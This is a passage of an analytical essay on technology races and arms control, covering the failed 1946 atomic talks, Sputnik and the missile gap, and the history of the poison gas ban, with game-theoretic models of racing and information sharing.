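### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. He had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he disliked having foreign missions on Soviet soil. Holloway thinks that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. By criticising Baruch and offering a reasonable-sounding alternative, they could keep the Americans from gaining politically from their monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

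Gromyko added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". This suggests a different explanation, that the American terms preserved the monopoly for too long. None of the American plans included a halt to bomb production at the outset, and *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Baruch and his advisers wanted a deal only if the United States made no substantial compromise. They conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of a deal and, like the Soviet Union, was negotiating for propaganda.

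It is also possible that no inspection system could have satisfied both sides. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have located Soviet mines and plants at a time when some American generals favoured a preventive attack and American planners had great difficulty finding targets. Openness could also have hurt the United States, which had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and had reason to keep that number secret. Changing who employed the inspectors would not have helped much, because a Soviet physicist predicted that any international control body would probably be American in practice.

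Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning that the obstacles would have prevented an agreement even if one or two had been absent. They think better policymaking in Washington would probably not have been enough. Success would have needed a very different world, such as one in which Stalin died in the autumn of 1945 or the United States and the Soviet Union were equal in both atomic and conventional arms.

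The evidence best supports the view that Stalin would have refused international control whatever the terms, because he was already trying to build a bomb before he saw any American terms. The terms he was offered certainly made refusal easy to defend. They could also have mattered more than the record shows, since he was never offered a deal that stopped American production early, so the evidence is not conclusive.

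### When a leader will share with a laggard

The plan from Oppenheimer's group had offered countries without the bomb one incentive, a share in peaceful nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this kind of bargain mathematically. The model is intended for AI, but its structure applies to any race towards a decisive technology.

Two states build up knowledge one discovery at a time. In each period a state can pay 1 to do research, which may or may not produce a discovery. Each discovery is worth *α* per period. The two states split the value of discoveries they both have, and the leader keeps the full value of those it alone has. If the leader has made *A*₁ discoveries and the laggard *A*₂, their earnings per period, before costs, are:

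- Leader: *αA*₂/2 + *α*(*A*₁ − *A*₂)
- Laggard: *αA*₂/2

With *α* at 0.9, a leader with five discoveries earns 3.15 and a laggard with three earns 1.35.

Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. At some unknown point, one state makes the decisive discovery. That state gains a prize in every later period, and the other suffers a loss.

In the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the laggard restarts its research or the leader stops sharing, both resume racing. The laggard gets technology without paying for research, the leader is sure of reaching the decisive discovery first, and both have fewer accidents.

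Whether they accept depends on what each expects from a race. A laggard just behind the leader has a good chance of winning, so it would rather race. If it is far behind, the leader expects to win anyway and sees no reason to share. Stafford and Trager calculate an example in which winning is worth 1 per period and losing costs 4:

| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard | Leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
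| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Would hold back | Would share | Deal |
| 3 or more | Would hold back | Prefers not to share | Race |

When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1, there is no gap between the leader and the laggard at which both would accept the deal. Higher stakes make the laggard keener to race when it is close, but they also make the leader more afraid of losing, so it will share with a laggard further behind. If the stakes are high enough, both would accept the deal at some gap. The result also requires that ordinary discoveries be valuable enough for the laggard to keep researching however far behind it falls, but not so valuable that the leader refuses to share any.

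Paying the laggard to stop its research can fail where sharing the technology works. The leader keeps pulling ahead until it no longer fears the laggard, and then it stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will not stop its research in the first place. Sharing the technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to resume its research.

### The model and 1946

The two sides disagreed about how far behind the Soviet Union was. Groves expected the American monopoly to last about twenty years, and many policymakers shared his confidence that it would last. Franck's group had estimated only three or four years, and two senior science officials had told the secretary of war in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four. Stalin believed that he could catch up. The Americans therefore acted as if they were too far ahead to need a deal, while Stalin acted as if he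 was too close to want one. In Stafford and Trager's example, only one side refuses at any given gap because both know its size, but both can refuse when they disagree about it.

This fits the American insistence on keeping the bomb until the last stage. If Truman's advisers had believed the shorter estimates, they would have had more to gain from an early bargain, though Stalin might still have turned it down.

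In other ways the model fits 1946 badly. In the model, the race ends when one state makes the decisive discovery, but in 1946 the United States had already made it and the Soviet Union could still follow. The model's leader also keeps the prize, while Baruch and Gromyko both proposed, at least on paper, to abolish the bomb for everyone. Stalin would almost certainly have refused a deal that matched the model, in which the Americans kept their bombs and he received reactors in return for not building bombs of his own.

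Stafford and Trager's own historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which offered states without the bomb something close to those terms. Several of these states were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but still far enough away for civilian nuclear help to be useful. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that some historians doubt the United States meant the treaty as a trade.

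The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on international control in 1946 partly because only the Americans had shown what they could do. Hiroshima, the Smyth Report and the Bikini tests gave Stalin a fair idea of how advanced the American program was, while the Americans had to guess at a Soviet program that had not yet tested anything. A survey of Soviet uranium and plants would have corrected their guess, but Stalin was unwilling to reveal that information before the Americans gave up anything.

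## What rivals learn about who is ahead: Sputnik and the missile gap

In 1946 American officials had to guess how far Soviet scientists had got with the atomic bomb. But when the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit on 4 October 1957, Americans could track it for themselves. Sputnik weighed about 184 pounds and carried no weapon, but the rocket that lifted it was an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), built to carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States.

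### What Sputnik showed

The Soviet Union had already flown this missile 6,000 kilometres on 21 August and announced the test five days later, according to Military Wiki. President Eisenhower was cautious about that report. In *The President's News Conference* (1957), held on 9 October, he pointed out that nobody had invited Americans to watch the test. The Soviets said the missile had landed in the target area, but he said "you can make target areas the size you please". Sputnik was harder to doubt because other countries could track it across the sky.

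Eisenhower agreed that Sputnik proved Soviet rockets had very powerful thrust, which he called important. Otherwise, he said, the satellite did not raise his fears for the country's security by "one iota". A missile is useful in war only if it can hit its target, and a satellite launch reveals little about how accurately a rocket can deliver a warhead.

The National Security Council (1957), which advises the president on defense and foreign policy, met the next day. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, said the launch had not surprised him. Almost a year earlier, American intelligence had estimated that the Soviets could launch a satellite any time after November 1957. Donald Quarles, the deputy defense secretary, admitted that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the government had thought. He also explained that the Soviets had combined their satellite and missile programs and set out to be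 first. The Americans had kept the two programs separate and given missiles priority. The Soviet lead in satellites was therefore a poor measure of who was ahead in missiles.

Quarles even saw an advantage in the launch. Sputnik had flown over almost every country without protest, which helped establish the freedom of space that American reconnaissance satellites would need.

Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned against drawing American scientists into a race to do everything before the Russians. Eisenhower told the meeting to stand by the existing satellite plan. Arthur Larson, who ran the government's overseas information agency, hesitantly disagreed. He thought repeated defeats of this kind would do tremendous damage, and suggested trying to be first with a manned satellite or a flight to the moon. Over the next few years American policy moved towards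 Larson's view.

### The American response

The United States launched its first satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958, just under four months after Sputnik. The launch used the army's Jupiter-C rocket instead of the navy's Vanguard, which was the rocket for the official satellite program. Eisenhower had approved spending $110 million on that program. EARTH Magazine's *The Birth of NASA* reports that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California completed its work on the satellite in less than three months.

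On 7 February Defense Secretary Neil McElroy set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). DARPA's *ARPA is born* lists the agency's first research areas as space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuel. In September the *National Defense Education Act of 1958* authorised 1,000 graduate fellowships for the first year and 1,500 for each of the next three.

NASA, the civilian space agency, opened on 1 October 1958 with 8,000 employees and an annual budget of $100 million. It inherited both from an older aeronautics agency, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the response to Sputnik. The large sums came later, with NASA receiving more than 4% of the federal budget from 1964 to 1966, according to *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

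Before Sputnik, the United States was giving long-range missiles top priority and spending $5.2 billion a year on military research and development. Its first ICBM, the Atlas D, became operational in September 1959. By 1965 the country had produced more than 1,000 ICBMs.

The Americans imitated Sputnik in the sense that they sped up the satellite and missile programs they already had. Their engineers learned much less about what was feasible from Sputnik than the Soviets had learned from Hiroshima. Americans mainly learned that the Soviet Union might be ahead.

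### The missile gap

Many Americans concluded that a country ahead in satellites must also be ahead in missiles. In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel Eisenhower had commissioned, finished a secret report on defence against a Soviet attack. Its contents soon reached the newspapers, and one ran the headline "Enormous Arms Outlay Is Held Vital to Survival". Politicians began to speak of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

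American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about how many ICBMs the Soviets had or would soon have:

| Estimate made | By | For | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 1960 | 100 |
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 1960 | 500 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | End of 1960 | 36 |
| 1960 | Army and Navy | Mid-1961 | 50 |
| 1960 | CIA | Mid-1961 | 150 |
| 1960 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | 200 |
| September 1961 | Most agencies | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
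| September 1961 | Air Force | Mid-1961 | About 50 launchers |

The first three rows come from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, which reports that the Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960. The next three come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last two from a joint intelligence estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even the estimate of September 1961 was too high if Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, is right that the Soviets had only four ICBMs.

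Part of the error arose because analysts spent years estimating how many missiles the Soviets could build, and readers took these estimates as forecasts of how many they would build. The Defense Department began to give a figure for the probable number only in January 1960. The evidence was also thin. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) acknowledged that its missile estimates relied far more than its bomber estimates on indirect evidence and on ideas about how the Soviet military thought.

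American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union, but Air Force officers could still argue that the missiles were in the areas not yet photographed. The Air Force stood to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missiles because it would operate the American missiles bought in response. The Arms Control Association makes this point but adds that nobody can be sure of the officers' motives.

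Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged Americans to overestimate his country's missile force. After Sputnik he boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he answered that the number of missiles mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power".

Kennedy received a CIA briefing on Soviet missiles in July 1960, so he knew some of the evidence. When he asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles referred him to the Defense Department. The CIA's estimates were still far too high, and Kennedy could reasonably say that the matter was uncertain. JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes him as saying that if the country had to err, he wanted it to "err on the side of security".

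Satellite photographs largely settled the question in 1961. The estimate of that September also offered a reason for the small Soviet force. The first Soviet ICBM, the rocket that had impressed the world by launching Sputnik, was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a smaller missile. The Soviets did have an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries in Europe.

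### A model of races under uncertainty

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use a mathematical model to ask whether a race becomes safer when rivals know how far apart they are. Two states compete to be first with a dangerous technology. Each has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. More safety slows a state down, so its performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally.

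A state gets 1 if it wins and the technology works, 1 − *η* if its rival wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *η* is *enmity*, the loss a state suffers when its rival wins. Enmity may be high because the two states are already hostile, or because the technology would give the winner a great deal of power. The United States would probably have taken fewer risks to beat Britain to an atomic bomb than it took to beat Germany.

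The better performer does not always win, because research involves luck. The chance that the first state wins is

e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where *m* is *decisiveness*, or how surely the better performer wins. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance whatever it does. With a performance lead of 0.1, the better performer wins about 65% of the time when *m* is 6 and 88% when *m* is 20. A decisive race tempts states to give up safety, because a small gain in speed is then likely to change the result.

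The model has three versions:

- **Unknown:** neither state knows any capability, including its own.
- **Private:** each state knows only its own capability.
- **Public:** each state knows both.

When each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, more capable states take more care because they expect to win anyway. A weak state cuts corners on safety in the hope that its rival is weak too, even when the rival is too far ahead for this to help. Revealing a wide gap makes both states more careful, because the laggard sees that it would gain little by hurrying and the leader sees that it can be careful and still win. Revealing a narrow gap between two strong states makes them less careful, because each had expected to win comfortably and now learns that a little less safety could decide the race.

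#### A fully decisive race

The effect of the gap is easiest to see in the limit where *m* is infinite and the better performer always wins. Suppose both states know that the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *η*)*s*.

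The leader therefore has to choose a safety level at which overtaking is not worthwhile:

- *s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *η*)*s*
- *ηs* ≤ Δ
- *s* ≤ Δ/*η*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1 (min(1, Δ/*η*)). The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level.

| Gap | Leader's safety, enmity 0.9 | Chance of disaster | Leader's safety, enmity 0.3 | Chance of disaster |
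|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 89% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 56% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 11% | 1 | 0% |

When enmity is 0.9 and the gap is only 0.1, a leader that kept its safety at 0.5 would lose. The laggard could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.4, for a payoff of nearly 0.4, whereas letting the leader win would give it a payoff of only 0.05. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.11 to remove the laggard's incentive to overtake.

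#### When openness helps

Before states reveal their capabilities, nobody knows whether the gap between them will be wide or narrow, so Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the average risk. In their main simulation, where enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that level. They also find that the race is always at least as dangerous when each state knows only its own capabilities as when states don't know even their own.

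Decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a weapon ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and extra effort could not reliably bring a country closer to building a bomb. By 1942, American and British officials were much surer of what they had to do. If the model is right, states should share information about their capabilities early, before they know exactly how to build the technology.

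The danger also grows if the loser can cause a disaster, for instance by running risky tests of its own. Each state's caution then partly benefits its rival, so each has less reason to be cautious.

### How well the model fits the history

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare four historical cases with the model:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | South Africa's nuclear program: low risk | ICBM race: high risk |
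| **Public information** | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

Sputnik made public that the Soviets were ahead in the space race. The United States was close enough behind to catch up within months, and it sped up, as the model predicts for a narrow gap. But the model describes how much safety states give up for speed, and most of the evidence from 1957 and 1958 is about new agencies and more money. The model treats each state's budget as fixed, so it cannot explain why budgets grew.

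Evidence that the Americans also gave up safety is weak. The failed Vanguard launch of December 1957 does little to suggest haste, because the council's minutes of 10 October show that the test vehicle was already on its way to Florida for a December test. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was probably less dangerous than many other races. Their example of its risks is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, long after the Americans had reached the moon.

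The ICBM race fits the private version of the model because the United States believed it was behind and hurried. But the model assumes that each state knows how likely every level of rival capability is, and that no state can lie about its own. Khrushchev lied about Soviet missile capability, and Sputnik made the lie easier to believe. The launch gave Americans accurate information about Soviet satellites, but they still had to guess about Soviet missiles, and they based their guesses partly on the satellites.

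Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its true capabilities. The American buildup after 1961 gives some reason to doubt this. By then the United States had learned that it was ahead, with about 40 ICBMs to the Soviets' four, yet its force grew to more than 1,000.

The Soviet Union did not give up either. In March 1963, the American *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* judged that Soviet leaders would not accept being inferior, but reported no sign that they were trying to match American numbers. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* later concluded that the estimates of the 1960s had missed how much those leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. By October 1972, American intelligence put the Soviet total at 1,527 ICBM launchers.

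According to the model, the laggard should have slowed down once the gap was public. A defender of the model could fairly answer that it applies to a race to be first with a new technology, whereas by 1961 both countries had ICBMs and were competing over how many they had. But then the model offers little guidance about what happens once both sides have the weapon.

In the treaty example, many states known to be far behind have not tried to build a bomb. The model predicts this, but alliances and the threat of sanctions could have produced the same result. Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing would offer yet another explanation.

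### South Africa's hidden bombs

South Africa pursued nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first weapon thermonuclear, but all six were fission bombs, the type the United States used in 1945. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to start a fusion reaction.

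The United States was suspicious because South Africa would not allow international inspectors into its reactors, and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to the country. No rival started a bomb program in reply. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager attribute this to South Africa's secrecy. They say rivals did not know how far behind they were, and other governments did not realise how much progress South Africa had made.

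Secrecy may well have spared South Africa heavier sanctions. It is harder to show that secrecy prevented an arms race, because few countries could have joined one. The United States and the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons and no reason to copy a handful of fission bombs. South Africa's neighbours were hostile to its government but would have had little capacity to build a bomb even if they had known everything about the program.

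The gap was also probably not small. The hostile powers that Emery-Xu and colleagues mention are the two superpowers, and South Africa was more than 30 years behind the United States when it assembled its first weapon. A better test would be a hidden program whose discovery led a capable neighbour to start its own. South Africa's program shows that a state can build a few bombs in secret without setting off a race, but a race might not have started even if South Africa had announced them.

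### Choosing what to reveal

The model takes what the two states know as given. In practice, a government with a secret capability can often choose whether to show it. Green and Long's trade-off between political and military gain is sharpest for capabilities that stop working once a rival understands them. A new tank still works after an enemy learns of it, but a way of jamming enemy communications may not.

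In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) advise officials to ask whether a capability is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the United States lost much of this ability and took years to recover part of it.

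The United States made the opposite choice in 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. It exposed Soviet lies about the incident by revealing that it had been listening to Soviet air-defence radio. The United States had other ways to listen, and changing the Soviet communications system would have been slow and expensive.

In the 1980s the Americans revealed only part of a capability, letting the Soviets learn that aircraft could evade radar while apparently feeding them false technical details. Holmes points out that secrecy has a drawback even in war, because forces that cannot practise with a hidden weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly.

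Khrushchev's decision to show off the Soviet rocket largely fits Green and Long's argument. The Americans were already building ICBMs and had no defence against one, so the Soviet Union lost little by revealing that it had them, but Khrushchev had to hide how few there were. Green and Long note that an adversary is likely to disbelieve a bare claim about a secret weapon, and Khrushchev's boasts would have been less convincing without Sputnik. The bluff could last only until the Americans could count the launchers.

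Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state may reveal a weapon to provoke a reaction, for example to make a rival waste money. One of his tests is how quickly the state that reveals a weapon can take the next step. Khrushchev did badly on this test because the Americans responded by building usable ICBMs while the Soviet Union was still waiting for a missile it could deploy in large numbers.

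Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, object that revealing a secret capability also risks spreading the technology. Even a rival that could develop it alone in ten years might need only five after seeing that it works, which would shorten the leader's advantage by five years. Other countries may learn from the demonstration too. Sputnik carried little risk of spreading technology to the United States, because American engineers were already working on the same kinds of rocket, but the risk was much larger for Hiroshima.

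## Military value against revulsion: poison gas after 1915

The British army copied the German gas attack at Ypres within five months. But unlike the atomic bomb and the long-range missile, gas eventually came under a ban that most armies have kept. Writers on arms control usually explain this by weighing how useful gas was in battle against how much people loathed it.

### A ban with a gap in it

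Governments agreed to limit gas before any of them had a gas weapon that worked. The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, dated 29 July 1899, banned projectiles "the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. It applied only in wars among the states that had joined it, and lapsed if any other state entered the war. The United States did not join. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, attributes this to uncertainty about what such weapons would do and whether armies would need them. One American delegate, Captain Alfred Mahan, said that people had always called new weapons barbarous but had eventually adopted them.

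The declaration did not mention gas released from cylinders on the ground, the method the German army used at Ypres. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the ban covered only projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth call this technically correct, but they point out that Germany had already fired gas shells twice, at British troops in October 1914 and at Russian troops in January 1915. Both attacks failed, and neither set off the kind of race that followed Ypres, presumably because rivals had little reason to copy a weapon that didn't work.

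Before April 1915, the armies seem to have been held back more by the lack of an effective gas than by unwillingness to use one. French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, within weeks of the outbreak of war. Watts also reports a more favourable view of the declaration, that it helped to restrain both sides for a considerable part of the war, but the early use of tear gas is evidence against this.

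American newspapers wrongly reported that France had an artillery shell that released poison gas. No such weapon had been demonstrated, but Scharre and Lamberth think the reports may also have encouraged Germany to develop its own gas before it lost the race for a weapon that could end the war.

### What four years of gas achieved

The cloud at Ypres injured or killed about 6,000 French troops and caused others to flee. The Germans made little use of the gap in the line, partly because their own soldiers were reluctant to advance into the gas. At Loos in September the wind blew some of the British gas back over the British trenches, while the Germans were largely unharmed.

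Both sides then moved to gas shells, which depended less on the wind and plainly broke the 1899 declaration. They also developed deadlier gases and better protection. Watts cites estimates that the armies fired as many as 66 million gas shells and that gas affected more than a million soldiers. Scharre and Lamberth put the deaths at about 90,000, less than 1% of the 17 million people killed in the war. That is about one death for every 700 shells, and the rate was actually lower because gas from cylinders caused some of the deaths.

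Deaths are an incomplete measure of the effects of gas, which can slow an army down without killing anyone because soldiers in masks see less, breathe with difficulty and shoot less accurately. Gas also frightened people. Watts quotes a war memoir whose author thought that people overestimated the physical harm and that the psychological harm was worse. Gas could lie in low places for days, whereas a shell burst was over in an instant.

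Gas did not decide the war. Germany had an advantage on the first day at Ypres because the attack surprised the Allies and they had no masks, and neither condition held once they had masks.

### The Geneva Protocol and the stockpiles

The officers who wanted to keep gas were in a minority. One of them, General Amos Fries, who headed the US Chemical Warfare Service, thought it as sporting to fight with chemicals as with machine guns. By 1918 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which normally deals with governments in private, had publicly appealed against gas. In 1922 the five main victors agreed on a treaty prohibiting its use in war, which described gas as condemned by "the general opinion of the civilized world". The treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the prohibition and extended it to bacteriological weapons.

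The protocol banned only use, and several governments reserved the right to retaliate. In a reservation that Watts treats as typical, France declared that it was bound only towards other states that had joined, and that it would no longer be bound towards an enemy if that enemy or any of its allies used gas.

A government that relies on a right to retaliate with gas needs a stockpile of it. By the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. These stockpiles were legal, and the Geneva Protocol partly depended on them because it had no inspectors or penalties of its own.

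That arrangement did little to protect countries that could not retaliate with gas, such as Ethiopia and China. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the protocol. Japan, which had signed but not ratified it, used gas in China. Scharre and Lamberth describe the amounts used in China as small, while Watts describes repeated use of chemical shells and large-scale casualties among soldiers and civilians.

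### Why the main armies held back in the Second World War

Apart from isolated incidents in Poland, the armies fighting in Europe did not use gas against each other between 1939 and 1945. The German government murdered people with gas in the Holocaust, so its restraint on the battlefield cannot have come from a general horror of gas.

#### Fear of retaliation

The wars in which armies did and did not use gas fit this explanation fairly well.

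| War | Could the other side reply with gas? | Did armies use gas? |
|---|---|---|
| Western Front, 1915–18 | Yes, within five months | Yes |
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | No | Yes |
| China, from 1937 | No | Yes |
| Main armies in Europe, 1939–45 | Yes | Almost never |
| Yemen, 1960s | No | Yes |
| Iran and Iraq, 1980s | Not at first | Yes |
| Syrian civil war | No | Yes |

The Western Front is the exception, because both sides continued to use gas long after the other could retaliate. Scharre and Lamberth's explanation is that gas was untried in 1915, so Germany could hope it would break the deadlock, while by 1939 everyone knew that it would bring retaliation without much changing the battle. On this account, retaliation deters only when an attacker expects to gain little from striking first, and those expectations fell only after the experience of 1915 to 1918.

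Germany's decision not to use gas at the end of the war is harder to explain. By early 1945 it was losing and Allied bombers had already wrecked many of its cities, so it had less to fear from retaliation. It had also developed nerve agents that the Allies did not have. But deterrence depends on what a government believes, and in 1943 an industrial chemist had told Hitler that the Allies probably had nerve agents too.

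#### Military reluctance

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues that restraint depended on how each armed service preferred to fight, because services neglected weapons that did not suit their approach. Gas suited static trench warfare, but the German army of 1939 planned to win by moving fast. An advantage of this theory is that it also addresses the cases where restraint collapsed. Britain's air force was organized around bombing an enemy's homeland, so it was ready to escalate when the chance came.

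Britain's plans for resisting a German invasion count against the theory. Scharre and Lamberth say that British planners preferred explosives for the landing beaches and meant to use gas on ports under German occupation. General Alan Brooke, who commanded the forces defending Britain, later wrote that he had intended to use gas on the beaches as well. Under either plan, an army with little enthusiasm for gas was prepared to use it first when the country's survival was at stake. The United States also considered using gas in its planned invasion of Japan. Reluctance probably explains why so few officers pressed for gas in ordinary operations, but they might have overcome it in a desperate one.

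#### A moral taboo

Richard Price, who wrote a history of the chemical weapons taboo, gives more weight to the idea that gas is not a legitimate weapon. Watts quotes his argument that the 1899 declaration was unusual because it treated gas shells themselves as unacceptable, rather than forbidding their use only against civilians.

The British and American plans suggest that any taboo was still weak in the 1940s. The war may have strengthened it. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that after the great powers had fought a total war without gas, people could more easily believe that civilized nations did not use it. If so, the taboo was partly a result of the restraint it is supposed to explain.

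The best evidence for a taboo may be how seldom anyone has used gas against people who could not retaliate in kind. Watts cites a count of only six wars with chemical weapons among the hundreds fought in the twentieth century, but most armies in those wars had no gas, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems. The use of gas in Ethiopia and China does not help decide between a taboo and fear of retaliation, because it fits the latter but would also fit a taboo that the "civilized" powers applied only to each other.

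#### A line that both sides could see

Scharre and Lamberth add an argument from Thomas Schelling, who studied how enemies can cooperate without talking. A rule of "no gas" avoids the questions that "some gas" would raise about how much, where and against whom. Each side can therefore guess that the other will settle on it, and any violation is obvious. Commanders could also keep gas in central stores, out of reach of junior officers who might have started a gas exchange by accident.

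A clear line helps only when both sides already want to hold back. The best available explanation of why they wanted to is that they feared retaliation and expected little from gas. Holding back was easier because few generals were asking for gas.

### Iraq, Iran and the Chemical Weapons Convention

In the 1980s Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and against Kurdish civilians in Iraq, although both Iraq and Iran had joined the Geneva Protocol. Iran had no gas at first and could only protest. Whether it later used gas is disputed. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used chemical weapons extensively, but United Nations investigators, who confirmed Iraqi attacks several times, never established that Iran had used gas. Iran denied using it but later acknowledged that it had developed a chemical weapons capability late in the war, so the Iraqi attacks led to at least the beginnings of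 imitation.

They also led to restraint. The Australia Group began restricting chemical exports in 1985, and in January 1989 governments met in Paris with the war in mind and called for a new convention. Watts notes that many states had refused to go beyond the ban on first use without verification. Easing tension between the United States and the Soviet Union made verification possible, and the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993.

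The Chemical Weapons Convention bans possession as well as use, so members must destroy any chemical weapons they have. They may not use gas even in reply to a gas attack. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) counts 193 member states. In July 2023, the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared.

Fear of retaliation in kind restrained armies in 1940, but it cannot explain why most armies do without gas now. States that have given up their gas can no longer threaten to reply with it, so their restraint has to rest on other threats, on habit and law, or on a belief that gas is not worth having.

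Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria used gas against its own people before it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and again afterwards. Many of the victims were civilians without masks. The UN Security Council had acted on Syria's chemical stocks even though Russia was Assad's ally, which suggests that the norm against chemical weapons had some strength. But Wasil and colleagues report that the later penalty for using the weapons and failing to cooperate with inspectors was the loss of certain rights and privileges under the convention, and a government fighting for survival could tolerate that.

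### What makes a ban work

Scharre and Lamberth use gas and many other cases to develop a general account of arms control. In their account, whether states want a limit depends on the weapon's military value and on how horrible it seems, a judgment that covers cruel injuries, harm to civilians and threats to political stability. For a limit to be feasible, states need a clear rule that they can follow in war, some way of seeing whether others are following it, and the agreement of every state whose participation matters. Success is more likely when fewer states have to agree.

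Their account builds on two legal studies. Watts looks for features that make weapons easy or hard to regulate, and Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, looks for features that successful bans share. The table compares their views on the main points.

| | Scharre and Lamberth | Watts | Crootof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | The main obstacle, weighed against horror | Probably the most important factor | An obstacle, above all if no other weapon does the same job |
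| Suffering | One part of horror | Matters most when doctors cannot treat the wounds in the usual way | Adds little unless it arouses the public |
| Clear rule | Essential | Not on the list | Helps, especially if the ban is narrow |
| States that must agree | Fewer is easier | Not on the list | The states that make or use the weapon must join |
| Public campaigns | Not a separate factor | Can overcome other obstacles | Help, but do not decide the matter |

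Watts adds that states are less willing to ban a weapon their forces already rely on, and that weapons able to upset the balance of power usually escape regulation. Crootof notes that earlier rules on similar weapons help new regulation succeed. Later in 2015, she merged the two lists into twelve factors in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*.

Gas scores reasonably well on most of these lists because poison had long been prohibited, the rule was simple, and gas had a bad reputation. It scores poorly on two counts, because armies had stored it in large quantities and could hide it.

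### The criteria on other weapons

#### Submarines

At the 1899 Hague conference, Russia proposed banning submarines, which many delegates thought were useful only for defending coasts. The conference voted the proposal down. Submarines remained under the old rules for attacking merchant ships, which required a warship to give warning and see the crew to safety before sinking the vessel. A submarine that surfaced to give warning lost its only protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew.

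German submarines mostly tried to follow these rules early in the First World War. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told their crews to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* without warning, killing more than 1,000 people, and in 1917 Germany abandoned restraint altogether. Watts reports that the American delegation to the 1922 naval conference received 400,000 letters and telegrams in favour of restricting submarines and 4,000 against. Governments reaffirmed much the same rules in the 1930s, but the rules collapsed again in the next war. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

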